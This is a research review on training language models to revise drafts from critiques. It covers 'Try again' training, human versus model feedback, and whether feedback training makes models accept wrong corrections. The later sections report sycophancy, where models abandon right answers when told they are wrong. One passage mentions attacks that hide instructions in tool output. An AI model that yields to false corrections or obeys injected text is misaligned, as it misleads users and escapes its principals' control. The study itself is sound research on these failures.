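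In one dialogue, the untrained Gemini model gave the same wrong answer three times, and by the end it had stopped reasoning before it answered. Klissarov and colleagues call the trained model's greater readiness to change "in-context plasticity". *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a simple cause of such repetition in small models that use software tools. Seeing a failed command in the transcript made all six models more likely to write it again, mostly because they copied text from the transcript. In 19% of cases, the most likely next command was an exact copy of the one that had just failed. A model might therefore become more "plastic" just by learning not to copy.

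Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained models over several turns with no critique, only a message such as "Try again" after each wrong answer. The reward favoured early success and penalised repeated answers. Compared with single-attempt training, this raised success within five attempts by up to 14%, and the gains carried over to other subjects. Qwen2.5 3B, trained on maths, improved from 79.7% to 88.5% on maths problems, from 19.5% to 26.6% on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and from 66.8% to 85.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. MMLU, like GPQA, has four options per question, so a model that never repeats an answer will eventually choose the right one.

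So transfer to new subjects also happens when the feedback has no content, although both DeepMind papers present such transfer as evidence of a general ability to learn from feedback. Liu and colleagues also found that single-attempt training produces a weak baseline for tests with several turns. When their single-attempt model failed a problem, it gave the same wrong answer on all five turns in about 70% of cases.

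Neither DeepMind paper reports a test-time control in which the model is only told to try again. To settle the question, someone would have to train one copy of a model with hints and another with "Try again", then test both with each kind of message. If the hint-trained copy gained more from hints than the other copy did, it would have learned something about using them. Gehring and colleagues came closer to this. They used test results as feedback and independent attempts as a baseline, both before and after training.

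### An independent test with critiques

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the training in either DeepMind paper with this control. Cupiał and colleagues used the RL2F dialogue format and added retries, but didn't train any models. Song and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to an independent replication. They trained Llama 3.1 8B over two turns, with critiques from a much larger Qwen3 model, and rewarded both answers. The last column below follows from the others, because a dialogue ends once an answer is right.

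| Task | Before: first → second answer | After: first → second answer | Wrong answers fixed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% → 11.9% | 35.2% → 63.6% | 6% → 44% |
| Shortest Path (grid puzzles) | 3.4% → 3.4% | 38.4% → 83.6% | 0% → 73% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% → 58.3% | 52.3% → 69.2% | 33% → 35% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% → 4.2% | 2.5% → 14.2% | 2% → 12% |

On the two puzzles, the model became far better at improving its answer after a critique. It had trained on thousands of puzzles of the same kind, so it may mainly have learned how to solve them. On MATH-500, training improved the first answers but hardly changed the share of mistakes the model could fix. On the much harder AIME problems, first answers didn't improve, but the share of mistakes it could fix rose from 2% to 12%. That fits the idea that a model learns to use hints on problems it can't solve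 alone, although AIME has very few problems.

Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. This made second answers less accurate on both logic puzzles and maths. The content of the critiques therefore mattered, but it sometimes included the solution. In one published example, the student makes a mistake in the last addition of a problem about a sum of cubes, and the critic writes out the correct total, 56,841, which is the final answer.

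### Learning to predict the critiques

Both research groups also trained models to write the teacher's half of the dialogue. The student sees the problem and its own wrong answer, without the teacher's private information, and has to predict what the teacher wrote. Song and colleagues combine this with the usual reward:

objective = expected reward − λ × (−log p(critique | problem, answer))

The part in brackets is large when the model assigns the teacher's critique a low probability, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. To predict "You never converted minutes to hours", the model has to learn to detect the missing conversion. It can therefore learn something from every failure, whereas the reward for a wrong answer is 0 whatever the mistake was. The difference is greatest on hard problems. If a model solves one problem in 1,000, it needs about 1,000 attempts to get one success, but it gets a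 critique after every failure.

The idea has a precedent in robotics. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) describes a language model that learned to continue recorded teaching sessions, in which people gave instructions and the model wrote code for a robot. This training improved non-expert teachers' success rate on new tasks by 26.9% and cut their average number of corrections from 2.4 to 1.9.

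In the RL2F experiments, a Gemini model that had learned to predict critiques could answer at test time, criticise its own answer and try again. This worked better than having the model learn from a teacher that knew the correct answer, which Klissarov and colleagues call surprising. They suggest that the teacher's critiques had helped the model build an internal evaluator.

If so, the training was valuable, but the result is evidence against the idea that the student learned to use outside information, since it did better without the information that only the privileged teacher had. Critiques in the student's own style may have been easier for it to follow, or learning to predict critiques may have made it a better problem solver. Results from Song and colleagues favour the second explanation. Adding the prediction task raised the accuracy of first answers, written before any critique, from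 35.2% to 88.0% on Knights and Knaves and from 52.3% to 56.7% on MATH-500. Further rounds of self-criticism also helped, but the benefit levelled off after a few.

### What later work does with a privileged teacher

Several later projects use privileged teachers to train agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. They mostly aim to make the agent act well without the teacher, and they have found that giving the teacher too much information can make training worse. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher score every token that the student wrote. (This is Haoran Liu, while Licheng Liu led the "Try again" study.) When the teacher could see a complete successful demonstration, training left the agent worse than before, because the teacher rewarded it for copying actions that didn't suit its own situation.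 Short comments on what had gone wrong at each turn worked better. *What and When to Distill* (2026) compares five sources of feedback in simulated household and shopping tasks and similarly finds that feedback tied to a particular action helped more than longer or more privileged information.

*SPROUT* (2026), a method for training software engineering agents, drops the dialogue with the teacher. Its developers considered adding a hint to the agent's context but found that the agent tended to repeat or answer the hint in its later work. Once they removed the hint for training, those replies no longer made sense. Instead, they write the correction as a step that the agent might have taken itself, with real tool calls and results. The agent learns to take that step but gets no practice in responding to someone else's comments.

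## Do correctors trained on their own feedback follow critiques from people?

People write only a small share of the critiques that correctors train on. Most come from the model itself, another model or a test suite, because these cost far less. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that using GPT-4o to simulate a human reviewer costs about 1.5% as much as paying a person. Developers hope that correctors trained this way will also follow comments from real users.

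Checking this requires training a model on one kind of feedback and testing it on another, but most studies use the same kind for both. The table gives examples of what researchers have measured. A dash means the table has no example of that combination.

| Feedback in training | Test: no critique | Test: own critique | Test: another model's critique | Test: execution feedback | Test: critique from a person |
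|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a fixed request | Kumar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Cook and colleagues | Gehring and colleagues | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
| Own critiques | — | Singh and colleagues | — | — | — |
| Another model's critiques | Paul and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Song and colleagues | — | — |
| Execution feedback | Gehring and colleagues | — | — | Gehring and colleagues | — |
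| Critiques from people | — | — | Wang and colleagues | — | Tandon and colleagues |

In the last column, the only trained correctors are those that practised on critiques from people. Studies that train a corrector only on its own critiques and then give it human ones seem to be very rare, if any exist. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that untrained models benefit from users' comments, but it is unclear whether practice with artificial feedback strengthens that ability, weakens it or leaves it unchanged.

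### The closest test

The nearest thing to a direct test is a 2023 study on database queries. *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* trained a simulator on the human comments in SPLASH, then used it to generate comments on about 2,400 faulty queries from a second system, EditSQL. For comparison, a program described the same faults using fixed templates, such as "find X in place of Y". The study trained one corrector on SPLASH alone, one on SPLASH plus the simulated comments, and one on SPLASH plus the template descriptions. It tested all three on comments written by people.

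| Comments in training | SPLASH queries corrected | EditSQL queries corrected | EditSQL queries made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.2% | 25.7% | 23.2% |
| Human and template | 31.2% | 25.7% | 26.1% |
| Human and simulated | 33.1% | 29.2% | 19.7% |

The two extra sets covered the same mistakes and differed only in how the comments described them. The template comments, though accurate, didn't increase the number of corrected queries, while comments that sounded like ones people write did. The gain on SPLASH is small, about 17 of 870 queries, but the result suggests that accurate comments aren't enough if their wording is unlike what people write.

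When the researchers kept only 5–20% of the human comments and simulated the rest, the corrector did about as well as with the full set. The templates also helped in that setting, but less. A small number of human comments may therefore be enough if simulated ones supplement them. But every corrector was trained on some human comments, as was the simulator, whereas a model that criticises itself has no human comments to imitate.

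The *ConvCodeWorld* experiments support the same conclusion for programming. They tested 21 models with nine combinations of compiler messages, test results and written comments, and found that training on one combination can limit a model's ability to use others. GPT-4o wrote all the comments, writing either as a novice who mostly repeats the error message or as an expert who has seen the correct code.

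### What a person's comment contains

Suppose Jennifer asks a model for a note to her dog sitter, and it writes, "Brush both dogs for 20 minutes every day. The brush is in the kitchen." Here are two invented critiques of the note.

| Critic | Critique | What the revision should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | "The note has no greeting and doesn't say when to brush the dogs. Add an emergency number, and use a numbered list so that the steps are easier to follow." | Add a greeting, a time, a number and a list |
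| Jennifer | "Bit bossy. And Max hates the kitchen." | Soften the tone and ask the sitter to brush Max somewhere else |

The model's critique spells out every change, but Jennifer's leaves them all to the corrector. "Bossy" is a matter of taste and can be fixed in many ways. The remark about Max adds a fact that isn't in the request, and the corrector has to work out that the brush can stay in the kitchen but Max can't. A corrector used to critiques like the model's might just add the sentence "Max hates the kitchen" to the note.

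The missing fact is the hardest obstacle, and more practice with self-criticism can't remove it. Let w be what Jennifer wants, x her request, y₀ the draft and c the model's critique of that draft. The model writes c using only x, y₀ and what it already knows, so

I(w; c | x, y₀) = 0

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero here because the model's critique adds nothing about Jennifer's wishes that the model couldn't already infer from the request and the draft. The critique can still help, since writing out an analysis gives the model more computation, but it will never mention Max. Tayal and colleagues make the same point about knowledge in general. If a mistake comes from a gap in what the model knows, its own feedback can't fill that gap.

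Human and model critiques also differ in length and style. The human comments in HelpSteer3 average 438 characters. When Wang and colleagues prompted an ordinary assistant model to criticise its own responses, its critiques were several times as long as those of their trained feedback model (the paper gives both three to four times and four to five times). The assistant model often asked for more detail, and when it revised its responses using these critiques, their average length rose from about 2,200 characters to about 3,600. A corrector trained on such critiques could learn that revising means adding text.

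Wang and colleagues decided that giving these long critiques to their edit model was "not practical", because they were too different from the feedback it had trained on. This is indirect evidence that correctors depend on the style of feedback they were trained on. However, this was a judgement, and they didn't report testing it. Their case is also the reverse of the one here, since their corrector was trained on human comments and would have received critiques from a model.

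A developer could try to make artificial critiques more human by having a model play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic such users are. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. On an index of similarity to real users, people scored 92.7 and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative and gave all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, while people pushed back. The simulators also rated the agent too generously. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

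These conversations were about flights and orders rather than drafts, but a corrector needs practice with the same behaviour that the simulators lacked. Other papers are more optimistic about simulators. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluations, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that simulators trained to judge each reply from the user's point of view give better feedback than prompted ones.

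### Learning from the user's next message

Real users comment on drafts whenever they continue a conversation, for example by complaining or pasting in an error message. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use these messages as training data without labels or scores.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The algorithm then shows the model the original question again, with the complaint added as a "future user message". The model doesn't write a new answer. The algorithm calculates how the complaint changes the probability of each token yᵢ in the old one:

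Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the conversation up to the answer and o is the user's next message. Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.6 without the complaint in o and 0.03 with it. Its A is log(0.03/0.6) = −3.0, so training makes the comma much less likely. If "YES" itself goes from 0.7 to 0.8, its A is +0.13, and it becomes slightly more likely. These changes apply to the model when it sees only x, so next time it should give the short answer without the user having to complain.

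The training data were 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, chosen because the users' messages contained some kind of feedback. A second run used the same number of conversations picked at random. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Benchmark | Before | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
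| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena Hard v2, hard requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but they seem to come from the users' messages. Training Qwen3 4B to imitate the old answers, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. With the new method, the score instead rose to 46.1, although the score on hard requests dropped from 9.0 to 7.8. In a set of illustrative examples, messages unrelated to the answer, such as a question about 27 × 4, left A close to zero throughout, so at least in these examples the model was responding to what users said about its answer.

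All these benchmarks score first answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can already use the user's message, and they find that the method works best when it can. They don't measure whether training makes the model better at revising. The method could suit lasting preferences like Jennifer's dislike of bossy notes. In tests with a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, Qwen3 4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. However, Qwen3 8B both simulated the user and judged the replies.

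### Making feedback unnecessary

The WildChat experiment uses feedback to improve the model's first answer, whereas training a corrector aims to improve revisions. If the experiment succeeds, users will have less to complain about, but the model may be no better at handling the complaints that remain.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, pursue the same goal in an unusual way. Their "feedback-conditional policy" reads the feedback first and then writes the answer that the feedback describes. For training, a model writes an answer o to a request x, and GPT-5 nano writes feedback c on it. Fine-tuning then makes o more probable given x and c. The ideal result is

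π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

where π_ref is the original model and p(c | x, o) is the probability that the answer would receive this feedback. Suppose the original model prints 1200 for the grooming problem 80% of the time and 20 the other 20%. A reviewer writes "correct and clear" about 5% of the wrong programs and 60% of the right ones. The products are 0.04 and 0.12, so a model told to expect "correct and clear" should print 20 in 75% of cases. At test time, the user simply asks for an answer that deserves praise.

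In a second stage, the model repeatedly generates answers with praise as the expected feedback, then trains on the new feedback it receives. The first stage raised the average maths accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B only from 27.0% to 28.8%, but the second raised it to 38.7%. This is about the same as the 38.4% reached by standard reinforcement learning with scores from the same reviewer.

The feedback clearly affects the model's answers. After the first stage of training, the model solved 68.5% of MATH-500 when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism, while Qwen's ordinary assistant version scored 76–77% either way. But the model never sees a draft, and it has learned to write answers that fit the feedback rather than fix the problem. When the feedback says an answer is incoherent, it writes an incoherent answer, whereas a corrector should write a coherent one.

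Luo and colleagues also compared two styles of feedback in training. Training on casual remarks in the style of a user led to 32.8% accuracy, and training on structured reviews led to 35.3%. The small gap is encouraging for training on users' remarks, but GPT-5 nano wrote both styles of feedback, so the comparison didn't include remarks from real users.

Written feedback can also be used to train a reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert on short stories. A small reward model learned to reproduce Claude's written assessments and then guided the training of Qwen3 8B, the writer, which again never read a critique itself. This achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than training directly on the expert's scores. Reward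 models that learned only the scores were much easier for the writer to exploit.

### Training both abilities together

A model can also learn to answer better and to revise better in the same training run. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called GOLF. The model writes several answers to a request, and a larger model scores and criticises them. All the failed answers and their critiques go into one prompt, and the model writes a group of revisions. For the grooming problem, one failed program might have the wrong units and another the wrong number of days, so each has a correct part that the other lacks.

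Reinforcement learning rewards both the first answers and the revisions. If none of the first answers succeeded, the algorithm also replaces one of them with a successful revision, so the model is trained to produce that revision from the original request alone as well as in response to feedback.

Removing the critiques lowered average results by 18.9% on open-ended requests and 4.9% on maths. Removing the other failed answers lowered them by 12.2% and 6.6% respectively. So the other failed answers helped slightly more than the critiques on maths, even though the critic had seen the correct answers.

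Huang and colleagues also tested revision on RefineBench, with and without its checklist as feedback. The checklist is unlike the critiques used in training, so this tests whether the training transfers to a different kind of feedback. The table shows the share of answers by Llama 3.1 8B that met every checklist item. The benefit of the checklist is the difference between the scores with and without it.

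| Training | Without → with checklist | Benefit, average | Biology | Chemistry | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% → 31.8% | 18.0 | 9.1 | 19.5 | 25.4 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 24.3% → 42.8% | 18.6 | 5.1 | 27.8 | 22.8 |
| GOLF | 28.4% → 57.1% | 28.7 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 25.4 |

Standard reinforcement learning made the model better at revising without help but hardly changed the benefit of the checklist. GOLF increased this benefit by more than 10 points, which is among the better evidence that practice with a model's critiques can help with feedback in another form. But all of the increase comes from biology and chemistry, and judging from the percentages, these sets have only about 22 and 36 questions. The benefit didn't grow in law. The checklist is also precise and complete, so it is far more like the model's critique in the dog-sitter example than like Jennifer's.

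### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing cells in the last column of the first table call for an experiment along these lines:

1. Researchers take one model and train four copies of it to revise their own fresh drafts, with the same tasks, reward and amount of computation. One copy only ever reads "Try again", one criticises itself, one gets another model's critiques, and one gets critiques from people.
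2. New participants ask for things they actually want, such as a note to a dog sitter, and comment on the drafts in their own words. They don't see a model answer.
3. Every copy revises the same drafts with the participant's comment, with only "Try again", and with a comment meant for a different draft.
4. The participants judge the revisions without knowing which copy wrote them. They check whether the revision makes the changes they wanted and keeps the rest.

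For each copy, let B be the benefit of human comments over "Try again", in percentage points. The share of the skill that transfers from self-criticism is then

transfer = (B_self − B_retry) / (B_people − B_retry)

where the subscripts indicate what each copy trained on. If B is 10 points for the copy that only read "Try again", 15 for the one that criticised itself and 30 for the one trained on human critiques, transfer is 5/20, or 25%. The formula is useful only if training on human critiques clearly beats training on "Try again".

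Researchers should calculate separate results for human comments that point out a fault visible in the draft and for those that add a preference or a fact. Self-criticism gives a model practice with the first kind, so its training probably transfers better to those comments. An overall average could hide a complete failure on the second kind.

The test would not be very expensive. Reliably telling a 70% success rate from a 75% one takes roughly 1,250 drafts per condition, or fewer if all the copies revise the same drafts. Comparing benefits takes more, because each benefit is a difference between two rates. SPLASH's annotators needed about six minutes per comment, so 1,250 comments would take about 125 hours, plus the time to judge the revisions. Anyone with a corrector trained on its own critiques could already run a rough version, because Wang and colleagues have published their human comments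 along with the drafts. However, those comments come from paid annotators who were told to write at least two sentences.

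## Does training a model to take feedback make it accept wrong feedback?

Annotators sometimes write mistaken comments, and users probably do so more often. Suppose the grooming program correctly prints 20, and a user writes, "You forgot that there are two dogs. Double it," although the program already counts both. A corrector that simply follows the comment will change the answer to 40, while one that checks the program's first line will keep it at 20.

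Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques in their input "may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately". The RL2F researchers raise a similar question about sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

### How training could reward obedience

The argument has four steps:

1. Nearly every critique in the training data is right.
2. A revision that follows the critique therefore nearly always earns the reward or matches the target.
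3. A model that checks critiques first gains almost nothing, and it loses reward whenever it rejects a sound critique by mistake.
4. Training therefore favours obeying without checking, and the model also obeys critiques that are wrong.

The data for Nvidia's edit model fit this description well. Wang and colleagues removed outlying ratings, which tended to be mistaken. They also removed comments that the editor had not used, so that the model "learns to apply every piece of feedback". Their reward model penalised edits that departed from the comments. The commenters were usually but not always right, so a few of the reward model's training pairs may have penalised an editor for rejecting a bad comment.

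*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) starts with less reliable critics but produces similar data. Its filter keeps a critique only if the strong model's revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. This discards the misleading critiques, which could have taught the model which feedback to reject.

In RL2F and in the work of Cook and colleagues, the privileged teacher comments only after a wrong answer, so the student is never told that a right answer is wrong. But the teacher may still misjudge where the student went wrong, even though it knows the final answer. Because the reward depends on the student's answer, a student that ignores a bad hint can earn more than one that follows it, which creates some incentive to check hints. However, the dialogue ends as soon as the student is right, so the student never practises defending a right answer.

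The last step of the argument is the least certain. A model may already be able to spot bad critiques before this training, and it won't necessarily lose that ability just because training doesn't reward it. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model might help preserve the ability, although Cook and colleagues trained without that penalty.

### When is a critique worth following?

Let p be the chance that a critique is right, G the gain from following a right one and L the loss from following a wrong one. Compared with leaving the draft alone, following the critique pays if

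p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

If breaking a program does as much harm as fixing it does good, acting on critiques helps on average only when they are right more than half the time. If people already rely on the program and breaking it does four times as much harm, the critiques have to be right more than 80% of the time.

A model can do better by checking each critique. Suppose its check accepts 90% of sound critiques and 20% of unsound ones. With G at 1 and L at 4, these are the average values per critique:

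| Critic | Follow every critique | Follow those that pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Right 60% of the time | −1.00 | 0.22 |

For the least reliable critic, the last figure is 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.22, so checking turns a harmful critic into a slightly useful one. With a perfect critic, checking only causes mistakes, so reinforcement learning would tend to remove it. In this example, checking helps only if the critic is right less than about 97% of the time.

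The loss L from following a bad critique matters as much as the critic's reliability. When training includes only wrong drafts, following a bad critique can waste an attempt but can't make a right answer wrong. L is then close to zero, so training does little to discourage the model from following bad critiques, even if there are many of them.

### Do trained models give in more easily?

When told that it was wrong, the model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. If correcting a wrong answer matters as much as abandoning a right one, responding this way helps only when that feedback is right more than 79–84% of the time (22/28 to 32/38).

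The problem grew during training. Telling the model it was wrong, whether or not its answer was correct, lowered accuracy by 3.2–3.7 points at the first stage and by 8.7–9.2 points after preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer better responses to worse ones. Neither stage trained the model to use critiques, so the result shows only that other kinds of training can increase deference.

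The most direct comparison for correctors comes from ExecCritic, where bad tests hurt the repair agent about as much after training as before. Training with sound tests apparently did not change how readily the agent accepts wrong feedback. A confident user might have more influence than a test result, though.

### Training a model to accept and to resist

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on disagreements where the other model was right and on ones where it was wrong. They had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters discuss quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The dialogues branched, so the researchers could compare what happened when a model changed its answer with what happened when it kept it. This gave 3,554 training pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The preferred reply accepts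 the other model's answer if it is right and resists it if it is wrong.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning and continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(d), where d = β × [log(π(good) / π_ref(good)) − log(π(bad) / π_ref(bad))]

π is the current model's probability for a reply, π_ref is the probability before this stage, and β (beta) is a setting. At the start, d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, d rises and the loss falls.

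The formula shows why the data need both pairs that reward accepting persuasion and pairs that reward resisting it. Suppose a model just becomes more agreeable, which moves d to 1 on the first kind and to −1 on the second. The losses are then 0.31 and 1.31. If the data had only the first kind, the loss would fall as the model learned to agree with everything. With equal numbers of both, the average loss is 0.81, which is worse than at the start, so the model can improve only by distinguishing good persuasion from bad.

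The experiments supported this. Models trained only to accept persuasion did poorly at resisting it, and vice versa. Balanced training on both made models better at resisting misinformation and keeping right answers when challenged, and it gave the best overall results on a mixture of good and bad persuasion. The dialogues between small models also worked as training data for a 70-billion-parameter model.

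Balanced training also helped models work together. Before training, when a stronger and a weaker model discussed a question, the result could depend on which answered first. After training, the stronger model consistently improved the weaker one's answers. A model's decision to switch depended on how plausible it found the competing answers. Judging by plausibility is sensible for quiz questions, but it helps little when a user supplies a fact that the model can't know.

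*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off using multiple-choice questions on knowledge and safety. After a model answered each question, it received three rounds of messages arguing for the right answer if it had been wrong, or for a wrong answer if it had been right. For DPO training, GPT-4o mini wrote ideal replies that refuted the misleading messages or accepted the sound ones. The table shows how often the messages persuaded Llama 3.1 8B to change its answer.

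| Version | Knowledge: right correction | Knowledge: wrong correction | Safety: right correction | Safety: wrong correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Told to be cautious | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Trained only to resist | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Trained on both | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

On knowledge questions, the original model accepted almost any correction, and training it only to resist corrections made it reject almost all of them. A better measure of judgement is how much more often a model accepts right corrections than wrong ones. Training on both right and wrong corrections raised this difference from 2 to 16 percentage points on knowledge questions. On safety questions, the original model's acceptance rate was 23 points higher for wrong corrections than for right ones, but after the same training it was 56 points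 higher for right ones.

Safety may have been easier because the model can often recognise a harmful answer from its content, whereas a specialised question about law or physics provides fewer clues. Even the balanced model abandoned nearly three quarters of its right answers on knowledge questions, so training on mixed messages doesn't guarantee good judgement.

### Few correctors practise on bad critiques

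Both of these studies train models to choose between answers, whereas a corrector has to revise a draft. In the closest experiments on revision, which mix their data differently, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained five models on 25,000 examples each, varying the share of drafts that were correct. Average benchmark accuracy was 39.9% with an even mix, 38.6% with only correct drafts and 36.8% with only incorrect ones. They connect this balance to robustness against adversarial critiques. But the training critiques approve correct drafts and fault incorrect ones, so the model learns from answers that need no change without ever practicing with a mistaken critic.

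In the REFINER experiments, including random feedback in up to half of the training examples did no measurable harm. This suggests that a developer could add some bad critiques to the training data without reducing a corrector's ability to use good ones. The experiments did not test whether training on random feedback made the corrector better at rejecting misleading feedback.

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a corrector on both sound and misleading critiques of free-form drafts and then measured its response to each. The data would be fairly easy to construct. One example could pair the correct grooming program with the misleading critique "Double it", and the target would be the unchanged program. Another could pair the same critique with a draft that prints 1200 because it doesn't convert minutes to hours, and the target would add the conversion without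 doubling anything. The second example matters because a corrector that learned only to ignore bad critiques might leave the real error in place.

### Can reasoning protect a model?

Practice with feedback might also make a model think harder about each critique, and so reject more of the bad ones. *Room to Reconsider* offers some support for this from models that were not trained as correctors. It found that the effect of a challenge depended on how much the model could write before answering again. When the model had room to reason, even a challenge that contained no information could help it correct itself.

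*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports a similar effect on maths tasks. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini were told that every answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Their performance dropped at first, then recovered and improved, apparently because the message made them recheck their work. Constant praise made them accept their first answers too readily. Some runs also used a form of majority voting, which could protect a right answer that the model had abandoned only once.

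Reasoning can also lead a model to accept a wrong correction. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how often models accept right corrections, using 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly and a simulated user who tentatively suggested the right answer. Llama 2 accepted 75.2% of these corrections when prompted to reason step by step, but the same prompting did poorly at preventing sycophancy. The model tended to find reasons for whatever the user had suggested. Three models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4–46.7% of right corrections. Models trained with reinforcement learning on their reasoning resisted wrong suggestions well and still accepted 64.8–79.6% of right ones.

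Wrong feedback is particularly hard to reject when it comes with a persuasive argument. Tan and colleagues tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on corrections with and without supporting evidence. Adding evidence raised acceptance of right corrections from 78.1% to 85.8% and of wrong ones from 32.2% to 40.9%, so misleading arguments swayed the models about as much as sound ones. To reject a well-written false critique, a model has to check it against something else, such as its own calculation or a program's output.

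Nobody appears to have measured whether training a model to use critiques improves this kind of checking. The published RL2F and social meta-learning experiments use cooperative teachers. An inexpensive first test would give the model sound and misleading critiques of the same drafts, before and after training, and measure whether the gap between the two acceptance rates grows. The quality of the arguments would need care, because a model that switches to the right answer because of a fake citation has become more accurate without showing good judgement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, uses invented papers and citations to argue for both wrong and right answers.

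### Mistakes and preferences

Resisting wrong feedback is useful only if the model can tell a mistaken claim from a preference. If Jennifer says a note sounds too bossy to her, she is almost certainly right, whereas she could easily be wrong about arithmetic. For a preference, p is close to 1, and L is small because a change of tone is usually easy to undo, so the rule favours doing what she asks.

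| Jennifer's comment | What the corrector should usually do |
|---|---|
| "The note sounds bossy." | Soften the tone |
| "I have three dogs now." | Use the new number |
| "Two times 20 minutes is 60 minutes." | Keep 40 and explain why |
| "Call it 25 hours, it sounds better." | Ask what the figure is for, or point out that the total is 20 |

The comment about a third dog is a factual claim, but Jennifer has better information about her household than the model has. The model's response should therefore depend on who has better information, as well as on whether the comment is about a fact. The request for 25 hours is harder because it is a preference that would make the text inaccurate, which might be fine in a joke but not in an invoice.

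A model that is too suspicious of feedback would be tiresome to use. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* gives an example in which a user asks for a concise version of a long explanation, a request that contains no claim to check. One leading model replies that it will be concise in future but leaves the explanation unchanged, while another shortens it. Obedience is also an advantage in a use that Wang and colleagues suggest, where users choose the model-written comments that match their tastes and have the edit model apply them.

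Whether a model should follow a request also depends on where the request comes from. Tayal and colleagues describe attacks that hide instructions in the output of software tools, and they call for ways to verify the source of feedback. A model should give weight to a user's demand to change the tone, but not to the same demand in a web page it reads.

Multiple-choice tests of persuasion contain no preferences, so they can't show whether training a model to resist wrong feedback also makes it resist reasonable requests. Many correctors are also trained to return only a revised draft, so they can't disagree politely or explain why they changed the text or left it alone. Tan and colleagues' training data include written refutations, and a corrector would need similar examples to learn to keep the right number and explain its decision to Jennifer.
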